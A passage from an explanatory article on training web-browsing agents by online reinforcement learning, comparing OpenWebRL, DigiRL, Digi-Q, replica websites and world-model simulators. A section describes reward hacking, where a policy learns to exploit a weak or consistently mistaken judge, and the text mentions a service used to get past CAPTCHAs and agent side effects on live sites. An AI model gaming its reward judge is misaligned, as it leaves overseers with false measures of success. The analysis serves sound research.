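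In each round, the system collected attempts until it had 48 groups of five, each with mixed results. The main run lasted 90 rounds with at most 15 steps per attempt, and took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. Another 50 rounds followed with a limit of 30 steps. The success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 47.0% before online training to 67.0% after.

Starting with short attempts seems to have helped, but only slightly on that benchmark. Agents trained with a fixed limit of 15 or 30 steps reached 65.0% and 65.4% respectively, which is about five or six fewer tasks out of 300 than the two-stage agent completed. The gap was wider on WebVoyager, where they reached 70.1% and 66.7% and the two-stage agent reached 74.1%. A limit of ten steps was too short for the longer tasks.

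Training collected about 54,000 attempts, but the 140 rounds used only 33,600 of them, all in mixed groups. At least 20,000 attempts, more than a third, therefore never contributed to an update, though the websites still received the clicks from them.

Live pages load slowly, with a delay that Hu and colleagues put at half a second to two seconds per step. At ten steps per attempt, a single browser running 54,000 attempts would spend between three and twelve days waiting for pages. *OpenWebRL* therefore ran 80 to 100 browsers at once, each in its own container, an isolated software environment that keeps crashes and old cookies from affecting other attempts. The system retried pages that failed to load, ended attempts after ten minutes, and recorded whether the agent or something outside it had caused each failure. If the browser system or the judge broke down, it could drop the attempt from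 the training update.

The agent received only the latest screenshot, everything it had written at earlier steps, and a sentence or two about what its last action had changed. For example, it might be told that a click opened no new page, or that a field contains "New York, NY" although it typed something else. In a run limited to 15 steps, removing these messages lowered the score on Online-Mind2Web by 8 points. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning lowered it by almost 24, since the agent then had no record of what it had seen or tried.

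At each step, the agent could issue several actions in a row, such as clicking on a search box, typing and pressing Enter. This saves time, but the agent doesn't see the result of each action before taking the next. In the Lisbon task, it could choose a rate and press "Book" before looking at the terms. In the paper's error analysis, misplaced clicks were more likely when several actions ran before the next screenshot.

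That analysis covers 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web, from test runs without the commercial browser service that gets past CAPTCHAs.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Access and environment, such as blocked pages, CAPTCHAs and pages that didn't load | 51% |
| Reasoning, such as overlooking one of several requirements | 27% |
| Reading or operating the page, such as clicking the wrong element | 13% |
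| Unclear tasks or a mistaken judge | 9% |

So in about half of the failures, the website or the connection stopped the agent, usually while it was doing something sensible. These failures affect training as well as the score. If a site blocks all five attempts in a group, the group drops out of training and only time is lost. But if it blocks two and the other three succeed, GRPO makes the actions in the blocked attempts less likely, although nothing was wrong with them.

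*OpenWebRL* also tried training an agent to copy only its successful new attempts, as *WebGym* did. Excluding attempts that the environment cut short, success on Online-Mind2Web fell below 30% with this method and rose above 50% with GRPO. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the copying agent was also trained without the filter for mixed groups. *WebGym* did get steady gains from copying, with a larger model and far more tasks, so learning from failures may matter most when tasks are few.

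### When the policy learns to please the judge

*Reward hacking* happens when a policy earns more reward without getting better at the task. *OpenWebRL* reports an example in which its usual judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was replaced with Qwen3-VL-8B, a weaker model not trained as a judge. The training reward rose higher than with the better judges, but the agent's real success rate ended up substantially lower.

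If the judge in the Lisbon example overlooks the cancellation terms and passes attempt 2, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the three passed attempts get an advantage of +0.58 each. The policy then books the cheapest non-refundable room more often in the next round, and the judge passes those attempts too. The average reward rises throughout. Occasional random errors by the judge would partly cancel out, but the policy can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes every time in the same situation.

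In one of the paper's examples, the judge caught a mistake that was visible only in the screenshots. The task was to find the closest five-star dentist to the zip code 98011. The agent searched a health website, filtered for five stars, and named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The answer sounds right, but the agent never changed the location, so the site had measured the distance from Quincy, a different place in Washington State.

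False passes, where the judge rewards a failed attempt, do the most harm when the agent is still weak. If the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the judge is right about 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures, it passes 16% of all attempts correctly and another 16% wrongly, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures. The judge in *WebRL* was about 80% accurate overall, though it may not have been equally accurate on successes and failures.

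Bai and colleagues deliberately made their judge stricter by giving it checklists. In one task, the agent had to list the food groups that a diet excludes and give the diet's reasons for excluding each. It listed the groups but gave only general reasons. The judge passed this attempt when it saw only the task description but failed it when it had the checklist, and a human evaluator also failed it. Checklists also made GPT-4o reject more attempts that people considered successful. This is a reasonable trade-off because rejecting a success only wastes an attempt, while accepting a failure gives the agent a bad example to copy.

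A good judge is also expensive. A typical *OpenWebRL* run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545. To avoid this expense, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a judge, using 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. The smaller judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 90% of 500 new attempts, and agents trained with either judge averaged about 68% on three benchmarks.

The small judge can agree with GPT-4.1 and still be wrong, because it may have inherited the larger model's mistakes. The final tests used other models, o4-mini and GPT-4o, as judges, which gives some protection against this. But all three models come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes.

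A judge can assess success accurately and still miss harm, such as the stray message to the hotel. *OpenWebRL* instructs its judge to check whether the agent completed the task and whether the evidence supports its answer, but not whether the agent did anything else. Besides the list of actions, the judge receives only three recent screenshots.

### What protected the websites during training?

Researchers from Microsoft and partner universities worked on both projects, so the two papers also show how people at a large company have trained agents on live websites. Most of the precautions the papers describe keep the training running.

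| | Bai and colleagues | *OpenWebRL* |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites that turn the agent away** | GPT-4o detects blocking, and the system stops choosing tasks on sites that do it often | The system retries the page, and can blacklist sites that stay unreachable or hostile to automation |
| **CAPTCHAs** | The agent's instructions tell it not to solve them and to try another site | The final tests used a service that solves them |
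| **Traffic** | No limit described for the sake of the sites | Rate limits during data collection |
| **Separation of attempts** | A separate browser session for each | A separate container for each |
| **Purchases, accounts and forms** | No rule described | No rule in the description of the training system |

Like the copied desktops in *TClone*, a container can't undo what the agent has submitted to a website.

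In its discussion of broader impacts, *OpenWebRL* warns that errors can compound over many steps, which is a particular concern when agents make purchases, submit forms or make other changes. It proposes human confirmation and limits on which sites the agent may visit as safeguards for deployment. But the agent was already acting on live sites during training, with tools that let it click anywhere, type anything and open any address.

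The choice of tasks probably kept the risk low. Most examples in the two papers ask for information, such as the date of a marathon or the right amount of food for a cat. Some ask the agent to put clogs or a sofa in a shopping cart, but not to pay for them. Neither paper describes giving the agent saved logins or a payment card during training, and without them it could hardly have completed a purchase. This may have prevented more harm than any of the precautions in the table.

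It also seems to have been a by-product of the available tasks. Both teams describe in some detail how they selected tasks, but neither mentions removing any because of possible side effects. The agents could still reach forms that require no login. Neither paper reports an accident or mentions checking for one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

### What only acting can teach

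Agents trained online learned behavior that recordings of careful people rarely contain. The *WebRL* agent searched a map for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" and got nothing useful. It had learned to shorten the query to "Pharmacy near CMU" and search again. Agents trained by copying tended to repeat the failed action. Qi and colleagues found that the *WebRL* agent got stuck midway through tasks far less often than those agents did.

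During training, the average length of the *OpenWebRL* agent's attempts fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Its success rate also rose, which suggests that it was wasting fewer clicks. The share of steps in which the agent wrote about what was blocking it rose from 14% to 24%. This share comes from matching phrases in the agent's text, so it may not reflect why the agent acted as it did.

Online learning also keeps up with changes to a site, as the *DigiRL* phone agent did while a copy that was no longer trained got worse. This benefit ends when the team stops updating the policy, because the experience it learned from then gradually goes out of date, as offline data does.

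An agent trained this way mostly practises recovering from harmless mistakes, such as a bad search term or a wrong page, rather than from a wrong booking. The shorter step limit in *WebGym* may narrow this practice further, since Bai and colleagues suggest that the limit helps partly by leaving less room for late recoveries. The resulting agent is more efficient but has had little practice in noticing a mistake many steps after making it.

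## Which learns more from the same experience?

"Sample efficiency" usually means how much an agent learns from a given amount of data. For web agents, the phrase mixes at least five resources: demonstrations, practice tasks, attempts at those tasks, verdicts from a judge model, and computing time. A method can use less of one by using more of another, and the five carry very different risks for other people. *OpenWebRL* reports figures for all five.

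| Cost | Amount for the 4-billion-parameter agent | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 412 | None when the agent copies them, but somebody had to act to make them |
| Tasks | About 2,200 | None until an agent attempts them |
| Attempts | About 54,000 on live websites | Every click reaches a real site |
| Judge verdicts | 43,200 in a typical run | None for the site, though the judge's provider receives screenshots |
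| Computing | About 300 hours on B200 chips | None for the site |

The 412 demonstrations also carried risk, because they came from a "teacher", the much larger model Qwen3-VL-235B, acting on live websites. It attempted each of 15,601 tasks four times, for about 62,400 attempts, more than in all of online training. At the illustrative accident rate used earlier, these attempts would have caused about 62 accidents, on top of the 54 in online training. A strong teacher should make fewer bad clicks than a beginner, and the 412 came from only one part of this collection, so fewer attempts might have been enough to produce them. But counting only the selected demonstrations leaves out the teacher's other attempts on live websites.

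Demonstrations can be collected without this risk. For the tasks that Wei and colleagues used, researchers had written scripts that solved each type of task on WebArena's replica websites, and recordings of those scripts became the training data. The scripts took programmers time to write.

An agent can also use more computation to learn from fewer attempts. Digi-Q, for example, compares up to 16 possible actions for each recorded phone screen, whereas an online method would have to try those actions out. When attempts are dangerous, this is worthwhile even if it takes a lot of computation.

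### The same phone tasks, with and without practice

The closest thing to a fair comparison was done on Android phones. In *Digi-Q*, Bai and colleagues tested several training methods on two sets of tasks. The General tasks mostly involve looking things up, and the Web Shopping tasks involve searching shops' websites.

| Training | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 22.9% | 25.0% |
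| Filtered cloning, offline | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, with online training | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Letting DigiRL act during training raised its two scores by 15.5 and 9.7 points. Replacing offline DigiRL with Digi-Q, which also never acts during training, raised them by 12.2 and 10.4 points. A better method of learning from logs therefore raised scores about as much as letting the agent act. The differences between Digi-Q and online DigiRL are too small to rank them, since repeated runs of the same method varied by two or three points.

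The methods shared a starting agent, a judge and the test tasks, but they differed in model size and amount of experience. Digi-Q estimates values with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, while DigiRL uses small networks on top of a frozen image encoder, so some of Digi-Q's lead may come from the bigger model. The offline methods had 1,296 attempts for Web Shopping and 1,008 for General. Online DigiRL started with 512 attempts and then collected more, but the paper doesn't give the final number.

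The websites had changed too. Newegg, one of the five shops in the tasks, often blocked the agent, and Costco's site stopped it from using the Enter key. Bai and colleagues say these changes are the main reason some Web Shopping scores were lower than in the original DigiRL paper, where the online agent had reached 67.2%. Blocking lowers every method's test score, but it can also spoil an online learner's training. The tie on Web Shopping may therefore slightly overstate how well offline learning compares with online learning.

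The table has no row for Digi-Q with online training, so it doesn't show whether online training would still add ten points when the offline method is already good. Bai and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, partly because the Q-function would have to stay reliable as the policy moved away from the one that produced the logs.

### DigiRL: a third old attempts, two thirds new

In *DigiRL*, Bai and colleagues trained a phone agent in two stages, first with offline reinforcement learning on logged attempts and then with online learning. The original experiment held the number of attempts roughly equal. Much of the later work on offline-to-online training of such agents followed its example.

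Both stages copy selected steps. A value network V estimates the chance of success from each screen, and a step's advantage is

A = λⁿ · r + (1 − λⁿ · r) · (V(next screen) − V(current screen)),

where r is the attempt's final score, n is the number of steps left, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term gives credit for the eventual success, and less of it to earlier steps. The second gives credit for an immediate improvement. The agent copies a step only if A exceeds 1 divided by the step limit, which is 0.05 for a limit of 20.

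Suppose λ is 0.9, and an agent looking for the Lisbon room opens the wrong hotel 18 steps before it completes the right booking. If V falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the advantage is 0.15 − 0.17 = −0.02, and training skips the step. When the agent goes back and V returns to 0.5, the advantage is about 0.33, and training copies that step. The agent therefore learns how to recover from the mistake but not to repeat it. Filtered cloning would teach it both, because it copies the whole attempt.

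In the online stage, another value network estimates the agent's chance of success on each task. Training favours attempts that did better than this estimate, so a success on a hard task counts for more than a success on an easy one. Bai and colleagues report that this filter alone made learning about 25% faster.

They compared agents trained on about 1,500 logged attempts with agents trained on about 500 logged attempts and 1,000 new ones.

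| Training | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning, logged attempts only | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning, logged then new attempts | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, logged attempts only | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, logged then new attempts | 71.9% | 67.2% |

The starting agent, trained to copy human demonstrations, scored 17.7% on Web Shopping, so the full method added almost 50 points. But the filtered cloning rows are a better comparison of old and new experience. Even this simple method gained 11 or 12 points when two thirds of its data came from its own recent attempts.

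A likely reason for the gap is that the online agent had more successes to learn from. The starting agent produced all the logs, and it succeeded on about 15% of the Web Shopping training tasks, so its 1,296 logged attempts should contain about 190 successes. An online agent improves as it collects data. If it succeeded in 40% of its 1,000 new attempts (the 40% is a guess), those alone would contain 400 successes. Logs from a better agent might have narrowed the gap. This fits the newer comparison, where the starting agent was stronger and offline learning did better.

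The age of the logs may also have contributed. They were out of date by the time the online runs began, and the offline agents had no newer data to learn from.

These experiments provide little evidence about learning to act where mistakes matter. Bai and colleagues left out groups of tasks that required a Google account, because running many copies of an account at once could trigger security warnings. They also excluded adding items to a cart, because it often led to CAPTCHAs. In the remaining shopping tasks, the agent opened a shop's website, searched it and selected a result, so repeated failures would be a nuisance at most.

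### Practice in a live browser

*OpenWebRL* repeated the comparison on desktop browsers, with a newer model and three benchmarks on live websites. The last row of the table shows MolmoWeb-8B, an agent trained only on recordings.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After cloning 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
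| After online training | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MolmoWeb-8B, over 278,000 recordings | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

The second row shows that the smaller agent matched MolmoWeb-8B's average after copying just 412 demonstrations, with no online reinforcement learning. Either each demonstration was hundreds of times as useful as one of MolmoWeb-8B's 278,000 recordings, or other differences between the two systems matter a great deal. The last two rows therefore don't establish that 54,000 online attempts taught more than the recordings did.

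The agents differed in several such ways, including their base models. Multi-action steps and written feedback helped the *OpenWebRL* agent, and its demonstrations came from a teacher that averaged 62.3% on these benchmarks. The MolmoWeb scores come from MolmoWeb's own paper, so the websites may have changed between the tests. However, the step limit favored the smaller MolmoWeb agent, for which the table lists 100 steps, compared with 30 for the *OpenWebRL* agents. MolmoWeb-8B was still ahead on WebVoyager, the oldest of the three benchmarks.

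The increase from 52.0% to 68.4% is much better evidence that practice helps, because the model, tools, step limit and benchmarks stayed the same. The trained agent also outscored its teacher by an average of six points, so it must have learned something from practice that it could hardly have learned by copying the teacher's successes. An 8-billion-parameter version improved similarly, from 56.7% after cloning to 68.7%.

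But this still doesn't show which approach learns more from the *same* experience, because the online agent had 54,000 attempts that the cloned agent didn't have. A fairer test would be to train a fresh copy of the cloned agent on those stored attempts with a good offline method, then compare it with the online agent. *OpenWebRL* doesn't include that test or an agent trained offline on all of the teacher's attempts, including the failures. Those attempts were already available and outnumbered the online agent's own.

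### More demonstrations, worse agent

Two experiments suggest that a cautious team can collect too many demonstrations before letting an agent act, even though demonstrations reduce the trial and error it needs.

*OpenWebRL* compared four starting points for online training of the same 4-billion-parameter model: no warm start, one pass over the 412 demonstrations, three passes over them, and three passes over about 1,900 demonstrations. All three models with a warm start did better than the one without. The model trained on 1,900 demonstrations began fairly strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the model that had made three passes over the 412.

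Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B on WebArena's replicas. Cloning ordinary demonstrations gave a success rate of 20.0%, which online training raised to 33.9%. Adding a stronger model's long written reasoning to the demonstrations raised the cloned agent's success rate to 24.5%, but after online training it reached only 30.3%.

Both papers suggest that heavy imitation makes the policy's actions vary too little. An agent that almost always takes the demonstrated action produces nearly identical attempts, which gives online learning little to compare. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment isolates the effect. The 1,900 demonstrations were less carefully selected than the 412, so their quality may have mattered more than their number. On Wei and colleagues' 165 test tasks, the difference between 33.9% and 30.3% is six tasks, which could be due to chance.

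The evidence for having *some* warm start is stronger. Without one, Wei and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model began at 6.1% and got slightly worse with online training. It often produced incomplete commands, such as a click without a target, so it rarely earned a reward.

Qwen3-VL-4B improved without a warm start from demonstrations, but unevenly. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, online training added 2.3 points without the warm start and 22.3 points with it. Both versions eventually earned similar rewards in training, but the one without demonstrations stayed about ten points behind in testing.

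### Offline baselines on the replicas

This table adds a set of comparisons on WebArena, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B. Qi and colleagues ran every method except the last, which is from Wei and colleagues.

| Method | Experience beyond the demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 20.6% |
| Filtered cloning | Logs from the first phase of WebRL | 23.0% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same logs | 28.5% |
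| DigiRL | New attempts at the first-phase tasks | 30.3% |
| WebRL | New attempts in every phase, with 500 new tasks each time | 42.4% |
| WebAgent-R1 | New attempts at 647 existing tasks | 44.8% |

WebRL scored 14 points higher than advantage-weighted regression, but the offline methods used only data from WebRL's first phase, while WebRL kept collecting more. The comparison shows that more experience of a suitable kind helps, but not how much an offline method could have learned from all of WebRL's data.

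DigiRL is the more useful comparison because it learned online but had only the first-phase tasks. It beat advantage-weighted regression by 1.8 points, or three tasks out of 165, and by six tasks with GLM-4-9B, another open model. So practising on the same tasks added little. The large gain came with WebRL, which kept adding tasks suited to the agent's current ability. WebRL also used a different learning rule, so the gain can't be attributed to the new tasks alone. But a lack of tasks seems to have limited learning at least as much as a lack of attempts, and new tasks can be written without putting anyone at risk.

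The 44.8% for WebAgent-R1 may include gains from earlier WebRL training. According to the paper's appendix, the 8-billion-parameter run started from a checkpoint that the WebRL team had released. If that checkpoint was the finished WebRL agent, the new training added only 2.4 points. The 3-billion-parameter run, which improved from 20.0% to 33.9%, is clearer evidence for online training, but Wei and colleagues report no offline reinforcement learning baseline for that model.

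### What theory says about combining the two

In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) adapt the coverage coefficient from offline theory to online learning. They define an environment's *coverability* as the smallest coefficient that any single dataset could achieve for all policies at once. They prove that if this number is small, an agent can learn efficiently online without such a dataset or any information about what it would contain.

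Suppose each page on the way to the Lisbon booking has three buttons, and every sequence of clicks leads somewhere different. After ten clicks there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. A dataset that covered them all would have to be spread evenly across them, so the coefficient for the tenth click is 59,049. If every wrong click led to the same error page, the dataset would need to cover only a handful of situations, and the coefficient would be about 6. Real websites fall between these two cases.

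Xie and colleagues also prove that some weaker kinds of coverage are enough for offline learning but not for learning online from scratch. One example is coverage of a single good policy. A recording of somebody doing the task well could exist for any environment, but that doesn't help an agent that has never seen it. A few good demonstrations can therefore save a lot of searching.

In the earlier ten-step example without recovery, an agent that was right half the time at each step succeeded once in 1,024 attempts. If demonstrations raise its accuracy per step to 80%, it succeeds about once in nine attempts. This warm start also avoids roughly a thousand failed attempts on live websites for each success early in training.

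This agrees with the results on hard tasks, where an agent without a warm start usually fails every attempt in a group, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. The theoretical guarantees don't cover GRPO, because they apply to algorithms that deliberately try uncertain actions, whereas GRPO samples actions that are likely under the current policy.

In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) study an agent that has logs and can also act. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits a Q-function to both the logs and the agent's new attempts, then chooses the actions with the highest Q-values. They prove that it learns efficiently if the logs cover one good policy and the environment's complexity stays within a technical limit.

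According to this theory, extra demonstrations shouldn't hurt, yet the agent given 1,900 performed worse than the one given 412. But the theory doesn't quite describe how web agents are trained. Hy-Q keeps the logs in its training data throughout, whereas *OpenWebRL* used its demonstrations only for the warm start, so they influenced later training only through the weights the warm start produced. WebRL's replay buffer, which did help, is closer to what the theory describes.

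Hy-Q also needs no pessimistic penalty, because it can test its own overestimates. On the earlier checkout page, it would press the overrated "Pay now and save 10%", get a reward of 0, and lower its estimate, while the logs would preserve its estimate for "Book". This corrects the Q-function very efficiently, but on a live website, somebody pays for a non-refundable room with each such test.

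## Can practice be moved off the live web?

Teams have two main substitutes for a live site. One is a replica website, which they can reset after each attempt. The other is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a site would show after each action, so the agent can practise without a website. Either one lets the policy learn from its own mistakes, but what it learns is useful only if the substitute behaves like the real web.

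### Websites that reset

A replica has pages, a server program that responds to clicks, and a database of hotels, prices and accounts. The team saves the database before training and restores it after each attempt. During an attempt, the agent can log in, pay with an invented card and delete the account.

Replica websites are hard to reset. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tried ordinary online training on WebArena's replicas. They could run only four servers, which limited the agent to four attempts at a time, and they restarted the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks.

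WebArena also has only a few websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) offers 153, which 57 volunteers built with coding agents over about five months. Around a third of its 3,518 tasks require a login, and slightly more than a third leave a lasting change, such as a booking. Benchmarks on live sites rarely include such tasks. The project needed volunteers because the coding agents left faults. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow features. Each site went through two or three rounds of human review at one to two hours per round, or about 300 to 900 hours for the whole collection.

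A cheaper option is to record the traffic between a browser and a real site and play it back. For *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) collected 15,600 such recordings with matching tasks. But a playback can return only what the real site sent during the recording. If nobody pressed "Pay now" then, there is no page to show when the agent presses it, so the coverage problem of logged data comes back. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that recordings are poorly suited to tasks that change a site's state, so they had a coding agent write more than 2,500 small websites from scratch for those tasks. A click on these local sites takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before, which made training 30–40% faster overall.

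### How VeriEnv rebuilds a site

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automated the whole process in a system called VeriEnv:

1. A coding agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real site. It writes the pages, the server program and a database.
2. It also writes scripts that start and reset the site, and a set of Python commands for reading the database.
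3. It operates the new site in a browser, looks for faults and repairs them.
4. A language model invents tasks. For each one, it writes a program that finds the right answer with the Python commands.
5. The program runs once. If it fails, the task is impossible or badly specified. If it works, its result becomes the rule for success.
6. The web agent attempts the task through the browser, without access to the Python commands, and the rule gives a reward of 1 or 0.

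In one task, the agent has to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and rent of the first. The program runs the same search on the database and gets "Reed-Hill Apartments". A correct answer must therefore contain that name, and no judge model has to interpret screenshots.

VeriEnv produced 149 sites with about 50 tasks each. On average, a site took 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60, or about $540 for all of them. Four graduate students checked a small sample and found that functions such as login, search and filters worked 90% of the time. Search was the least reliable, at 81%. They also found that 90% of the tasks could be completed.

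The success rules were right in only 76% of cases, no better than the 79% that *WebRL*'s trained judge reached on its own test. The most common cause of error was a reset that refilled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the programs reliably detects and repairs these errors. Until someone repairs an error, the agent gets the same wrong verdict every time, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

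Chae and colleagues trained two small models on 97 of the rebuilt sites, using filtered behaviour cloning on each model's own attempts, and left reinforcement learning to future work. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9%. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 3.0% to 12.7% according to the paper's table, a gain of 9.70 points, though the text gives 9.09. Out of 165 test tasks, Qwen solved 10 more after training and Llama, going by the table, solved 16 more, but both still failed more than five tasks in six.

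In a second experiment, WebArena's sites stood in for live ones. Agents practised only on VeriEnv's copies of them and kept improving over several rounds. They gained more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method in which agents practise on the original sites and a judge model provides the rewards. Reliable rewards may therefore matter more than an exact copy of the site, although the two methods also used different tasks.

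*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) supports checking synthetic sites before training on them. An agent trained on verified sites outscored one trained on unchecked sites by 6.2 points on WebArena-style tasks, 14.2 on the simulated shop WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++. Part of the difference may come from the reward, because the full method used more than a score at the end of each attempt. The gains were largest on the two benchmarks whose pages were most like the training sites.

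### Irreversible actions in a sandbox

Microsoft's Fara-1.5 agents learned from both live sites and replicas, which served different purposes. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a stronger agent, based on GPT-5.4, made the recordings that the Fara models copied. On live sites, the rules forbade this agent to create accounts, post on forums or take other irreversible actions. A filter also checked each question the agent asked a simulated user, and discarded the attempt if the question was about something like a real login or a final booking step.

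Tasks that end in an irreversible action ran on six replica sites, where the stronger agent could send an email instead of stopping at the draft. The replicas cover email, a calendar, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, a lodging marketplace, and scheduling. People recorded themselves using the kind of site being copied, and a coding agent built a replica from the recordings. People then sent it back for repairs, typically three to five times.

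The replicas also allow a much better reward. The system saves the database before and after each attempt and lists every row that differs. A judge model then checks whether the attempt made the intended change and no other. In the Lisbon task, the list would contain the new reservation and any unintended changes, such as a stray message to the hotel or a second booking for the wrong night. A judge that reads only the last few screenshots would probably miss these mistakes.

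In *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) built ten offline sites, including shops and travel sites. They deliberately made the sites easier to use by starting the agent logged in and leaving out CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. OpenAI's computer-use agent carried out tasks on these sites, and a 3-billion-parameter model then learned from the stored attempts by step-level reinforcement learning. The smaller model did no exploring of its own, so this is offline learning from logs collected safely on replica sites.

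### Do the skills carry over to live sites?

Several teams tested their agents on real websites after training on copies.

| System | How the agent learned | Test on live sites | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Copied its own successes on rebuilt sites | 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% → 20.5% |
| VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | The same | The same | 11.4% → 24.5% |
| WebFactory, 3B | Step rewards on a stronger agent's attempts | 90 tasks on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking | 20.4% → 53.4% |
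| Fara-1.5 experiment, 9B | Copied a stronger agent on four replicas | Tasks on the four original sites | 73.4% → 83.4% |
| Weblica, 8B | Cloning, then online reinforcement learning on recorded and synthetic sites | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% → 39.2% |

Every agent improved, so the skills do transfer. How much of each gain came from the replicas is less clear.

The Fara-1.5 experiment is the most direct test. Awadallah and colleagues built copies of a recipe site, Apple's site, Hugging Face and GitHub, trained a model on recordings from the copies, and tested it on the originals. They compared it with a model trained on a small amount of data about unrelated sites. The first model also had that data, so it had more practice overall as well as practice on the right sites. It scored higher than the comparison model on all four sites, by between 5 points on the recipe site and 13.5 on Hugging Face.

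*WebFactory* compared its agent with GUI-R1-3B, which learned in a similar way from human-annotated data and had a similar score, 37.0%, on the same live sites. Synthetic recordings can evidently replace human ones here, though the ten training sites also included shops and travel sites, so the agent was tested on familiar kinds of sites. A model trained on a large public collection of recordings also came close to VeriEnv's Llama agent, scoring 24.1%, but Chae and colleagues suspect that this collection overlaps with the benchmark.

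*Weblica* is the only system in the table whose agent learned by online reinforcement learning. The agent was first trained to copy 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model on real websites, and its 10.6-point gain includes the effect of that training. *OpenWebRL* trained a smaller model on live sites and raised its score on the same benchmark from 32.0% to 67.0%. Live practice looks much more effective in this comparison, but *OpenWebRL* also ran its tests through a service that gets past CAPTCHAs. When the *WebHarbor* team tried Online-Mind2Web, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks. No published study has trained the same agent with the same method on both live sites and copies of them.

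*WebHarbor* reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent, trained by reinforcement learning on its replicas, is competitive with leading open web agents on live benchmarks. If that holds for other models, live practice may offer little additional benefit for tasks that good replicas cover.

### Practising on imagined pages

A world model doesn't need a server or a database. In *DynaWeb*, the world model is a large language model that receives a text description of the current page, ôₜ, the agent's action aₜ and the task q. It then produces the next page:

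ôₜ₊₁ ~ p_φ( · | ôₜ, aₜ, q ),

where φ stands for the weights of the world model. Most clicks change only part of a page, so the model first describes the change, for example "the list now shows only refundable rooms", and then applies it to the page. The agent acts on the result, and the loop continues until the agent stops or reaches a limit. A model then judges whether the imagined attempt succeeded, and that verdict is the reward.

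*DynaWeb* trained its world model on recordings of real browsing. It also trained the agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on such recordings before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, it replaced half of the imagined attempts with real expert ones from the recordings. Imagined attempts lasted at most five steps and could begin in the middle of a recorded task, so the agent could practise on checkout pages without first searching for a hotel.

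On WebArena, the success rate of *DynaWeb*'s agent rose from 15.8% to 31.0%. An agent trained with *WebRL*'s method, which *DynaWeb* used as an offline baseline, scored 26.7%. *DynaWeb* doesn't compare its agent with one given ordinary online training from the same starting point, so the result doesn't show that imagined practice is as good as real practice. *DynaWeb* does show that the simulator needs training. When the same language model served as the simulator without that training, the agent reached only 20.9%. On live WebVoyager sites, the agent scored 35.4% after practice in the trained simulator and 28.6% after practice in the untrained one.

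Agents that trained only on imagined attempts tended to do worse than the supervised baseline. Those that trained on about 40% real attempts did much better, and raising that share further helped little.

*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a world model to produce recordings instead. An agent tried several actions on each simulated page, a reward model scored the results, and a tree search extended the promising branches. A model trained on about 4,000 synthetic examples solved 20.2% of its test tasks within three tries, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on 7,400 real trajectories. The lead is small, and the *WebSynthesis* model had also received separate training in reading web pages, which considerably improved the other model when it was added there too.

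### DreamGym and its hidden real data

DreamGym, a system by Chen and colleagues, goes further and uses no real attempts while the policy is learning. Its simulator, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, receives the whole history of the attempt and a few similar examples from a store of past experience. It writes out its reasoning about what the agent's action would do, then predicts the next page and the reward. It also writes new tasks by varying those the agent completes only some of the time. When Chen and colleagues removed this task generation, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

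One experiment compared DreamGym with ordinary online training, using GRPO for both. A transition is one step, made up of a page, an action and the page that follows.

| Real transitions during policy training | WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000, ordinary online training | 65.0% | 66.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
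| None, DreamGym only | 63.9% | 68.3% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| 5,000, after practice in DreamGym | 75.0% | 72.1% | 9.7% | 11.2% |

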